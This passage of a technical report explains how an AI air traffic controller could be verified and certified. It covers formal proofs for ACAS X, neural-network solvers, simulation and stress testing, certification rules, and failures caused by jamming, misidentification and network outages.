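For ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement. The FAA accepts in its AI roadmap that this does not work for learned software, because nobody can trace thousands of network weights to higher-level requirements. The FAA and NASA are exploring an alternative called Overarching Properties. Developers would have to establish intent (the specified behaviour is what users need), correctness (the software does it) and innocuity (anything else the software does is harmless). The FAA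 considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. An AI controller could pass every test of keeping helicopters out of the launch column and still have learned to send them over the howitzers, if no requirement covered that hazard.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) distinguishes the operating conditions for the whole system from the narrower "operational design domain" of its learned part. For example, the AI controller might have to handle any helicopter, while its speed predictor was trained only on those flying at 40 to 70 metres per second. The software therefore has to detect a slower helicopter and apply a fixed rule with a larger margin.

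European guidance calls for evidence that no safety gaps exist inside the design domain. It suggests dividing the range of inputs into small boxes and checking each one, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Five inputs cut into ten slices each produce 100,000 boxes. A million test cases spread at random would leave only about five boxes empty, but real traffic clusters around common speeds and routes, so recorded data would leave many more empty. Developers have to fill those boxes with simulated cases or bar the software from operating in the conditions they cover.

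EASA also wants an analysis of how stable the learning process is. A developer could train ten copies of the network from different random starting points and compare them. If nine handle crossing traffic well and one doesn't, the approved copy may perform well only because of its starting point, and the next retrained version may be worse.

The software claim, that the installed software behaves like the tested model, is easy to neglect because it looks like routine engineering. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes a W-shaped process, in which developers design, train and verify a model, then implement it on the target computer and verify it again. The second verification matters because the target computer may round numbers differently or run a compressed copy of the model. Either difference could reverse the ranking of two instructions with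 almost equal scores, so that the installed software turns a helicopter left where the tested model turned it right.

### Proving when advice is safe

The best-studied example of proof in this field is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to replace TCAS. It includes Xa for airliners and Xu for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts, and a computer then works out a table that scores each possible instruction in each situation. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

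Researchers did not try to prove that the whole table was right. They worked out a "safe region", the set of situations in which following a given instruction avoids a collision with no further instruction needed. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their theorem, which in words is:

if the aircraft start in the safe region, and the system changes its instruction only to one that is also safe, then however often it does so, no collision occurs

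The region in which an order is safe depends on factors such as closing speed, pilot response time and climb rate. In a simplified example, two airliners fly head-on at the same height, closing at 500 metres per second, and one gets an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A collision here means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds and pulls up at a quarter of a g, the aircraft is 100 feet higher 10.6 seconds after the order. The order is therefore safe if the two aircraft are more than about 5.4 km apart when it comes.

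If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, the distance rises to 7.9 km. If the other aircraft starts climbing at the same rate, no distance is enough. A proof that assumes a prompt pilot and a steady intruder would not have helped at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended.

The researchers compared their safe regions with a version of ACAS X then in development and found cases in which its advice fell outside them. Some might have been acceptable because a later instruction could still have prevented the collision, but each gave the designers a specific situation to examine that random testing might never have produced.

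Later work dealt with intruders that don't fly steadily. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game between two independent players and proves conditions under which one aircraft can always avoid the other. This is closer to what an AI controller needs for an uncooperative drone, but the safe region is smaller because the aircraft has to start its manoeuvre early enough to avoid the drone whatever it does.

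### Checking a neural network

The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each takes the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading and both speeds, and scores five options: no alert, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The networks don't match the table exactly, so a proof about the table wouldn't apply to them.

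*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program that could check such networks directly. Their nodes are "ReLUs", which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a toy network has one node, which gives an alert a score of max(0, 10 − d) when an intruder is d km away, and the score must be at least 5 within 5 km. The program looks for a counterexample, which would be a distance within 5 km where the score is below 5. The node outputs zero only at 10 km or more, which is outside that range. Within the range, the score is 10 − d, which is always at least 5. The property therefore holds for every distance in the range, including distances that nobody tested.

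Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main obstacle for earlier solvers. Reluplex avoids most of this growth by splitting a node into two cases only when it has to, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier solvers could.

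The researchers checked ten properties, among them:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "no alert" stays within a fixed limit | Held in most of the 45 networks; the solver ran out of time on the rest |
| With an intruder close ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "no alert" is never the best option | Held in all 42 networks checked |
| With a large vertical gap, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer before time ran out |
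| With a large vertical gap after a "weak left" instruction, the network either keeps it or ends the alert | False; the solver found a counterexample |

The second property is narrow, though it sounds like the most important one. It covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. They would close that distance in less than a second. The result rules out one absurd output but doesn't show that the network turned the aircraft in time. An approver should read the exact numerical conditions of every proved property, because a plain-language summary nearly always sounds broader.

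All ten properties also concern a single output at a single moment, with exact inputs and one intruder. Proving them doesn't show that the aircraft won't collide. To show that, someone would have to combine the network with a model of how both aircraft move and repeat the check over the whole encounter, including sensor errors.

The solver needs checking too. EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on the output without that verification. The same reasoning applies to a solver. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple way to confirm that no counterexample exists, so the developer needs a qualified solver or a second one written by someone else. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so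 rounding errors alone could produce a wrong answer.

### What the tools can handle now

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine benchmark in the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, and leading tools settle most of the checks in seconds or minutes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original method to convolutional networks, which mainly process images. This could help verify an AI controller that takes in traffic as an image.

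For networks with millions of weights, the usual check is much weaker and shows only that small changes to one particular input don't change the output. This is evidence that slight noise in a radar track won't change an instruction, but the instruction might already have been wrong, and the check must be repeated for each traffic situation. The language model with 7 billion parameters described earlier is far too large for the kind of proof done for ACAS Xu.

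Certification lags behind the tools. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report, reviews current methods and finds that it is still unclear how to certify AI with confidence, even for well-studied uses such as collision avoidance. A developer who wants proofs should therefore keep the learned part small and give it few inputs.

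### Why a proof about two aircraft doesn't cover a crowded sector

Suppose four aircraft are about to pass over the same point on the ground at the same time, with A and B at the same height, C just above them and D just below. A can avoid B by climbing or descending, C by descending, and D by climbing. Each pair has a proven escape, but no single climb or descent by A avoids all three other aircraft. The AI controller could turn A instead, unless two more aircraft block the turns.

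The proofs show that there is a safe instruction for each pair of aircraft, but the sector needs one set of instructions that is safe for every pair at once. The pairwise proof may also assume that the other aircraft flies straight, which is no longer true once the software diverts that aircraft to avoid a third.

The methods above cannot feasibly check the sector directly. Twenty aircraft, each described by three numbers for position and three for velocity, give 120 inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten slices would produce 10¹²⁰ boxes to check.

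Conflict detection avoids this problem because a loss of separation always involves a particular pair of aircraft. The small, separate checker described earlier tests every pair in a finished plan, so its proof only has to cover two planned paths at a time. It can reject a bad plan from any planner, but the aircraft then need another plan to follow.

Another way to simplify the proof is to give each flight its own volume of airspace. If the volumes never overlap and every aircraft stays in its own, the proof has to cover only one aircraft at a time, however many are flying. This suits drones and launch columns, but it uses a lot of airspace and depends on each aircraft staying inside its volume when the wind changes or an engine fails.

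Ground-based separation software has received some of this scrutiny. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions an automated test system for AutoResolver, NASA software that predicts and resolves losses of separation. It also mentions earlier work that used a theorem prover to verify an air traffic control algorithm. Both are useful precedents for an AI controller, but neither included shells or missiles.

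### Simulating encounters

Proofs assume particular behaviour, so developers also need to know how often real aircraft behave otherwise. An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft approach one another, usually built from radar recordings. It gives the probability of each combination of speeds, turns and climb rates. The simulator draws an encounter from the model and runs it twice, once with the safety system and once without. Over many encounters:

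risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system ÷ near mid-air collisions without it

If a million encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 200 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. The system may have caused some of those 200 by redirecting aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. An approver should ask for the number of caused near-collisions separately. A system that prevents 1,850 near-collisions and causes 50 has the same risk ratio as one that prevents 1,800 and causes none, but the second is easier to defend to the crews.

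*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that ACAS X significantly improved both safety and alert rates over TCAS across several sets of encounters. The newer system simulated for the Washington collision had a risk ratio below 0.1, but that figure covers only one accident. The learned fleets in the drone study by Sharifi and colleagues had a ratio of 0.29 relative to a set of rules, so it isn't comparable to ratios that measure a system against having no system.

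The accident rate depends on the number of encounters as well as the risk ratio. A system with a ratio of 0.1 in airspace with a hundred times as many encounters still leaves ten times as many near-collisions as before. Evaluators have to estimate the encounter rate, and the AI controller changes it. If the software routes helicopters and drones closer together to save time, encounters recorded before it was introduced no longer represent the traffic. Radar archives also contain little wartime traffic that mixes shells, drones and jets, so an encounter model for those conditions would have to come from exercises and guesswork.

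### Finding rare failures

Most simulated encounters end safely and reveal little. Suppose pilots respond very slowly in 1% of encounters, and near-collisions happen only in those encounters, at a rate of one in 10,000. The overall rate is then one in a million, so a million ordinary simulations would produce about one near-collision.

Rare-event sampling makes a rare cause of failure more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose 1% of pilots respond slowly, and this leads to one near-collision in a million runs. If the simulator makes half the pilots slow, a million runs produce about 50 near-collisions. Slow pilots are now 50 times as common as in reality, so each near-collision counts as one-fiftieth. The estimate is still one in a million, but it is based on about 50 events instead of one. The method works only if the developers have correctly guessed what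 causes the failures. If the real danger is a radar dropout that they left at its ordinary frequency, simulating more slow pilots won't reveal it.

Adaptive stress testing automatically searches for events that cause failures. A reinforcement-learning program controls the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors and pilot delays, to try to cause a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a test of ACAS X with two or three aircraft, where a failure is a near mid-air collision. The program receives an infinite penalty if it finds no failure. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, so it favours the most likely failures.

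For example, one route to a near-collision might need ten sensor errors, each with a 1% chance, for a score of −46. Another might need three pilot delays, each with a 5% chance, for a score of −9. The program ranks the second route higher, and engineers should also fix that one first.

The 2018 study used this method on prototypes of ACAS X while designers could still change them. It also describes a version that runs two systems together and looks for encounters in which only one fails. This version would suit an AI controller well, since developers could compare every new release with the previous one and look for encounters in which only the new one fails.

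A search for failures that finds none is weak evidence of safety, because it may have missed the situations in which the controller fails. The method also produces examples of failure rather than a failure rate, which testers have to estimate by counting failures over hours of operation.

### How many hours without an accident are enough

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in T flight hours is:

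chance of no accidents = e^(−rate × T)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit, testers need enough hours that a system exactly at the limit would have got through without an accident no more than 5% of the time. That gives T = 3.0 ÷ limit. For the international target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour:

3.0 ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 6 × 10⁸ flight hours

A test region with 500 aircraft in the air at all times would need about 137 years to accumulate the required flight hours. One accident during the test would raise the requirement to about 950 million hours, or 217 years. The count would also restart after every significant software update.

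Simulation makes the required number of flight hours manageable. Ten thousand simulators, each running one test flight at 100 times real speed, produce a million flight hours every hour and finish in 25 days. If each simulates a sector with 20 aircraft, they could finish in 30 hours, although flights that share weather and traffic aren't fully independent.

But the result holds only for the simulated world. Suppose 1% of real flight hours involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a drone with no network link, and that accidents happen in those hours at a rate of one per million hours. Those hours alone would contribute 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, twice the target. Another 25 days of simulation wouldn't change that. Once the simulators have run for a month, money is better spent on recording real traffic to find what they leave out.

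It also helps to divide the target among the layers of protection. As an illustration, suppose that the AI controller leaves a conflict unresolved once in 10,000 flight hours, the human controller misses one in ten of those, onboard equipment fails to resolve one in ten of the remainder, and one in 200 of what is left ends in a collision. Multiplied together, these give 5 × 10⁻⁹. Testers then need only 30,000 representative hours without an unresolved conflict to support the first figure, which 500 aircraft fly in 60 hours. (Those hours should still be spread across seasons and traffic levels.)

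The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the human controller and the AI controller use the same faulty radar feed, the human may miss almost every conflict that the software misses, which would make the accident rate ten times higher. A helicopter crossing artillery fire also has no onboard equipment as a backup. Without either safeguard, the AI controller has to be a hundred times better to meet the same target, and the test has to run for 3 million hours.

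Flight tests can show where the simulation is wrong, but they can't fill the gap. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developers fly a small number of scripted encounters that stay safe throughout, and don't expect these to prove that the system meets its safety requirements. ACAS Xa went through two major tests of this kind, then a nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States. Flying eight hours every day for nine months would total only about 2,200 hours. But if pilots in those flights respond more slowly than the simulated pilots, developers learn of an error in the simulation that running it more times would not have revealed.

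### What the certification rules cover

There is no finished standard for certifying an AI controller. The three main efforts are at different stages, and all began with simpler uses than separating mixed traffic.

EASA published its proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

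The proposal's exclusions may matter more to an AI controller than its requirements. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a blog post for drone pilots, lists systems that learn in service and systems with the potential for catastrophic failure among the exclusions. If the final text keeps the second exclusion, software that separates aircraft on its own authority could fall outside the framework, while software that advises a human controller would be more likely to fall within it. A blog post is weak evidence on such an important point, so a developer should confirm the exclusion with EASA before choosing a design.

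The European plan covers ground systems. The EASA terms of reference list the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and drone traffic services among those to amend, and EASA slides published by ICAO list conflict detection and resolution as a use of AI. EASA's *Information Session on NPA2025-06* (2025) treats a provider's people, procedures and equipment as a single functional system, so approving the equipment alone is not enough. It also states that the list of ground equipment needing formal approval is still unclear.

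The FAA's July 2024 roadmap covers AI in aircraft and related systems used in flight. It is a poor guide for a ground-based controller because it excludes the use of AI to make airspace more efficient, and the FAA was preparing a separate strategy for its wider activities. For now, the FAA deals with airborne AI project by project and wants companies to start with less critical functions. It estimated that shared methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. It expected work on systems that learn in service to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years.

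The third effort is a joint standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International, a US-based engineering body, calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so a developer who chooses that method now will be working before the standard covers it.

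| Effort | Learning in service | Ground systems | Military users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules | Reportedly excluded | Planned, through later changes to air traffic rules | Not bound |
| FAA roadmap | A research topic, with no approval method | Mostly outside its scope | Not bound; it covers civil aircraft |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Not covered; it addresses supervised models trained beforehand | Included in the working group's scope | Can adopt it voluntarily |

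A military developer could therefore field an AI controller without meeting any of the three. Following the draft standard would still be wise, because the same software may one day have to separate a tanker from an airliner. The civil authority would then ask for the evidence, and recreating training records years later would cost far more than keeping them.

### A verification matrix

The pass criteria below are illustrative. The third row applies the solver method to the whole stated range to avoid the weakness of the head-on property above, which covers only easy cases.

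| Claim | Method | Pass criterion | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Workshops, accident records and stress testing | Every hazard has a requirement and an owner | Hazards that nobody has thought of |
| The data cover the operating limits | Dividing the range into boxes | No empty box, or the software refuses to operate there | Too many boxes once several aircraft interact |
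| The learned part never gives a forbidden output | A Reluplex-style solver | No counterexample and no unfinished check | Sensor errors, and what happens after the first instruction |
| The checker finds every conflict in a plan | A proof for two paths, run on every pair | A complete proof, checked by a second tool | Traffic that no sensor detects, and aircraft that leave their planned paths |
| An instruction keeps two aircraft apart | A safe-region proof | Proof for the slowest pilot response allowed | Three or more aircraft |
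| The whole sector stays safe | Simulation with rare-event sampling | No unresolved conflict in 30,000 representative flight hours, or 3 million without other safeguards | Differences between simulated and real traffic |
| A new version is no worse | Stress testing against the old version | No likely failure that the old version avoided | Failures that the search didn't reach |
| The installed software matches the tested model | The same inputs on the target computer | The same instruction in every test case | Inputs that the test left out |
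| People can carry out their part | Timed exercises, and an examination by expert controllers | The slowest staff meet the time limits | Behaviour after months of routine use |
| A simple monitor catches what remains (run-time assurance) | A proof of the monitor and its backup | Proof for every situation in which the monitor may operate | Faults that the monitor shares with the AI controller |

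## Testing for jamming, misidentification and network failure

The proofs and simulations in the previous section mostly assume that the AI controller's data is roughly right. In them, a radar may misplace a helicopter by a few hundred metres, but the helicopter exists and has the right label. Jamming, a faulty router or a single odd flight plan can make that assumption false, sometimes for every aircraft at once.

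An AI controller depends on six kinds of information. Losing one of them is usually obvious, but false information can look normal, so the controller needs something to check it against.

| Information | If the controller loses it | If it is false | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The track goes stale or disappears | The software keeps traffic away from the wrong place | Radar, which doesn't need satellite signals |
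| Identity | A friendly jet shows as unknown | A friendly jet shows as a missile, or an enemy drone as friendly | Flight plan, take-off point, voice call |
| Intent | The software can only assume a straight path | An aircraft turns where its plan goes straight on | The latest track, compared with the plan |
| Time | The software can't put reports in order | Old positions look current | A local clock that runs without outside signals |
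| Communications | Instructions don't arrive | A crew acts on an old or altered instruction | The crew's readback, then the aircraft's movement |
| Status of other controllers | Nobody knows whether the next sector is working | A failed sector still shows as accepting traffic | A reply that only working software can give, or a telephone call |

Clock errors cause position errors. If a clock is off by 10 seconds, the software places an airliner about 2.5 km from its true position and a Mach 5 vehicle about 15 km from its true position. Many networks get their time from navigation satellites, so the same interference can affect both timing and position data.

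### Satellite-navigation interference

Aircraft and drones calculate their position from radio signals sent by satellites, such as those in the US GPS network. These signals are very weak when they arrive, so jamming can drown them out and leave the receiver without a position. Spoofing imitates the signals to make the receiver calculate a false position.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported in 2025 that losses of GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by that August. These figures are about two years old, and they depend on where airlines fly. If airlines avoid a war zone, the count falls even if the interference is as strong as before. A developer should therefore record interference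 in the area where the AI controller will work.

In the eastern Mediterranean, spoofing has made airliners' receivers place them at Beirut airport while they were flying elsewhere. If 20 aircraft all report the same point, software that relies on those reports will find 190 false conflicts and may miss a real one. Comparing the reports with radar would expose the spoofing within a sweep or two.

A slow drift takes longer to detect. Suppose spoofing shifts a helicopter's reported position sideways by 10 metres per second. The radar is accurate to 500 metres, so to avoid constant false alarms, the AI controller raises an alarm only when the radar and reported positions differ by more than 1 km. If the radar is wrong by 500 metres in the same direction, the alarm comes after 150 seconds, when the reported position is 1.5 km from the true one. Two aircraft with opposite errors of this size could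 be 3 km closer together than they appear.

Either the separation minimum has to include those 3 km, or the AI controller has to use radar positions wherever it has them and check them against satellite positions. The second option wastes less airspace but doesn't help with small drones at low level, which radar often misses. If a drone flying at 15 metres per second loses its satellite position, it could be anywhere within 900 metres of its last known position after one minute and within 2.7 km after three, so the airspace closed around it has to grow until something locates it.

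Some receivers also keep giving wrong data after the aircraft has left the affected area. The AI controller should rely on an aircraft's reports again only after they have matched another source for several minutes.

### What silence from an aircraft means

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft by radio and classes it as friendly if it returns a valid coded reply. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may have failed, or either the aircraft or the querying equipment may have the wrong code loaded.

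Suppose 1,000 friendly flights and 5 enemy missiles approach a base over several weeks, and IFF fails on 2% of the friendly flights. Then 20 friendly aircraft and all 5 missiles would not answer IFF. Crews who treat every silent track as an attack would be wrong 80% of the time, even though IFF works on 98% of friendly flights.

An AI controller can improve these odds because it has a list of expected flights. If it uses the list to correctly match 18 of the 20 silent aircraft to a returning mission, only 2 of the 7 tracks left unexplained are friendly, though that is still more than one in four.

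### Friendly-fire cases

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot ground-based air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. Britain's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the battery appeared to be the target. The Tornado did not answer IFF, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited what they knew about other traffic.

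Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, after operators mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that IFF had performed poorly in that war, that the Patriot was largely automatic, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Automation clearly contributed to these failures, but the software classified tracks by fixed criteria, not with a learned model.

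The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 21 December 2024 and narrowly missed another. Its crew had mistaken the jets, which were returning to their aircraft carrier, for incoming cruise missiles. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found the shootdown entirely avoidable. The investigation cited a quick series of mistakes in the final minutes and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it.

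Two losses in 2026 have only preliminary explanations. In March, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait while Iran was firing missiles and drones at Gulf states. All six crew ejected safely. US Central Command called it "an apparent friendly fire incident" and said Kuwait had acknowledged it, according to NDTV's same-day report, *From Aircraft To Lives*. NDTV also listed analysts' theories about the cause, from communication gaps to human error.

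On 4 December, a US F-16 went down off Oman. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter had hit it. President Trump said that the jet might have been hit or might have had a mechanical problem. Central Command confirmed only that it had rescued the pilot and was investigating. None of these accounts attributes the loss to AI, and developers should not use the case as evidence of any particular fault until Central Command publishes a finding.

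| Case | Identification | Displayed data | Time pressure | Authority to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No IFF reply | Track shown as an anti-radar missile | About a minute | Battery crew, in self-defence |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Jet mistaken for a ballistic missile | Largely automatic classification | Short, as for any ballistic missile | Patriot operators |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets mistaken for cruise missiles | Failed equipment contributed | Minutes | Ship's captain |
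| F-15Es, 2026 | Preliminary: "apparent friendly fire" | Not established | Gulf states under missile attack | Not established |
| F-16, 2026 | Unconfirmed: another US fighter | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The Tornado case shows why more time alone may not help. By the consent budget earlier in this report, a person needs about 17 seconds to see and judge a proposed change, so a minute was long enough to read the screen but too short to find out from other units what it didn't show. An AI controller should therefore tell weapon crews about a friendly flight before it comes within range. It should also give the time of the last update, so that crews can tell whether their list of friendly flights is current or stopped updating an hour ago.

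The AI controller must also avoid reinforcing a weapon system's misidentification. If it copies the label "missile" from a Patriot battery and shares it with everyone, the battery's crew may take the shared label as independent confirmation, when both labels came from the same software. Each label needs to carry its origin, and a track must never change from "unknown" to "hostile" because two copies of one report match. The power to declare a track hostile belongs to the command chain described earlier, and the AI controller shouldn't have it.

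### The UK flight-plan failure

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The software had to extract the part of the route that crossed the UK. A three-letter code on the route was ambiguous, and the software calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace before entering it, according to BTW Media. The software then shut itself down.

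Aviation News Online explains that this "maintenance mode" exists to keep incorrect data from reaching human controllers. The backup that was supposed to take over was in a different place with its own power and data feeds, but it had the same hardware and software. It received the same flight plan and, according to BTW Media, shut down in the same way about 20 seconds later.

Controllers kept aircraft apart throughout, but they had to cut traffic severely because the manual method for entering flight plans was designed for about 60 an hour, while the automatic system normally handled 700 to 800. Aviation News Online reported that the failure affected an estimated 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled. An independent panel later made 34 recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*.

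NATS runs the system under an operating licence that makes safety NATS's primary purpose and traffic volume secondary. Refusing to send a doubtful flight plan to controllers was consistent with that priority, but the system also stopped processing every other plan, which was disproportionate because nothing was wrong with them.

An AI controller should set a faulty flight plan aside for a person to correct and continue processing the others. If the software crashes, the system must not automatically send the message it was processing to the backup. Otherwise, anyone who finds one message that crashes the software can use it to disable both copies. The flight with the faulty plan may already be in the air, so the controller should reserve space around its track until someone has corrected the plan.

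### The US telecommunications outage

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States because its telecommunications network had become unreliable. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude traffic had reported intermittent radar and radio signals. The problem sometimes affected both primary and backup lines, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*.

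The latest official explanation comes from FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford, who testified to Congress on 1 December. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* gives his account of the sequence:

1. On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried to install a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. He returned on 13 November, unaware that the primary fibre-optic line had a fault that kept the router from configuring itself properly.
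3. He "forced it through", and the bad configuration sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line.
4. The flood spread through the network and reached the regional centres as unstable communications and data.

This analysis is preliminary because the FAA is still evaluating it. A day later, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also blamed poor network monitoring and said the equipment was not defective, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* cites a report by Cisco, which made the older routers, that said the contractor had put routers with a certain broadcasting feature in the wrong parts of the network. The article also reports that Juniper's parent company, which made the new routers,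 said they worked as the contractor had configured them. The companies agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network and disagree mostly about who was at fault.

Some people suspected that the FAA's new AI flow software, SMART, had caused the ground stop. Its supplier, Air Space Intelligence, said the stop was "not based on or a result of the SMART system" (WKNO, *FAA lifts the nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*, 2026). The supplier has an interest in saying so, but the FAA also ruled SMART out that evening (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026), and the later findings about the routers fit that conclusion. The FAA has found no sign of a cyberattack either.

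Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation had caused an outage when 68 earlier ones had gone without incident. Sixty-eight successes show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 4% of installations fail. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, and a 4% failure rate would mean more than 140 failures. Funk reports that a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned, so the earlier installations may not all have succeeded.

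An FAA employee helped trace the trouble to Arkansas hours after it began, according to The Wall Street Journal. In a similar outage in 2009, the system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers also failed. According to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, Bedford told Congress that he didn't think the safeguards introduced after 2009 had been effective. An AI controller needs an alarm that doesn't use the network it monitors, and testers need to check what happens when that alarm fails.

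Intermittent faults can also defeat a simple rule for switching to a backup line. If the AI controller changes lines after 10 seconds of silence, a line that drops out for 8 seconds in every 12 never triggers the switch, although it is down two-thirds of the time. The controller should instead add up the lost time and change lines after, say, 15 seconds of silence in any minute. If the backup line is just as bad, changing lines won't help, and the controller has to reduce its demands on the network.

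### How shared faults change the arithmetic

In both civil failures, the primary system and its backup stopped working for the same reason. This is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that people assumed were independent.

Take two identical safeguards, each of which fails once in every 1,000 demands. (A demand is an occasion when the safeguard has to work.) If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that also disables the other:

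joint failures = (shared fraction × failure rate) + ((1 − shared fraction) × failure rate)²

= (0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.0000509

That is about 51 in a million. With 100 demands a day, both safeguards would fail together about twice a year, instead of once in 27 years.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
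| 20% | 201 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Almost all of the 51 comes from shared causes. If those causes would also disable a third identical safeguard, adding one lowers the figure only to 50. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% lowers it to 11.

The fraction also depends on the type of fault. The UK backup had its own power supply, so a power cut at one site should have left the other running. For the ambiguous flight plan, the shared fraction was 100%. An approver should ask for separate figures for power, data feeds, software, clocks and maintenance staff, because one average can hide a fault that always disables everything.

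Measuring how often both safeguards fail together is slow if testers rely on ordinary failures. If they record 100 failures of one safeguard and the other also failed in 5 of them, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At one failure per 1,000 demands, recording those 100 failures would take 100,000 demands. It is much quicker to deliberately break each shared part, such as the radar feed, and see what stops, but this only covers shared parts that somebody has identified.

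A backup written by a different team can still fail on the same inputs as the main controller. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A backup that does a simpler job, such as keeping aircraft on routes that are already clear, should share fewer faults with the main controller than one that does the whole job.

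None of this arithmetic covers deliberate attacks, which aren't random. Jamming affects every satellite receiver in an area at once and may come just as a missile launch is due. It is safer to assume that deliberate interference will make every system with the same weakness fail at once.

### Why the AI controller can't stop everything

Many machines can safely stop when something fails, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures in November, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The order kept more aircraft from taking off, but controllers and pilots still had to land every one already in the air using the radios and radar that worked.

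By 5:50 p.m., at least 600 flights had diverted, including 496 that returned to their departure airports, according to myMotherLode's *The Latest*. Every diversion needs a new route, several radio calls and space at an airport when communications are at their worst.

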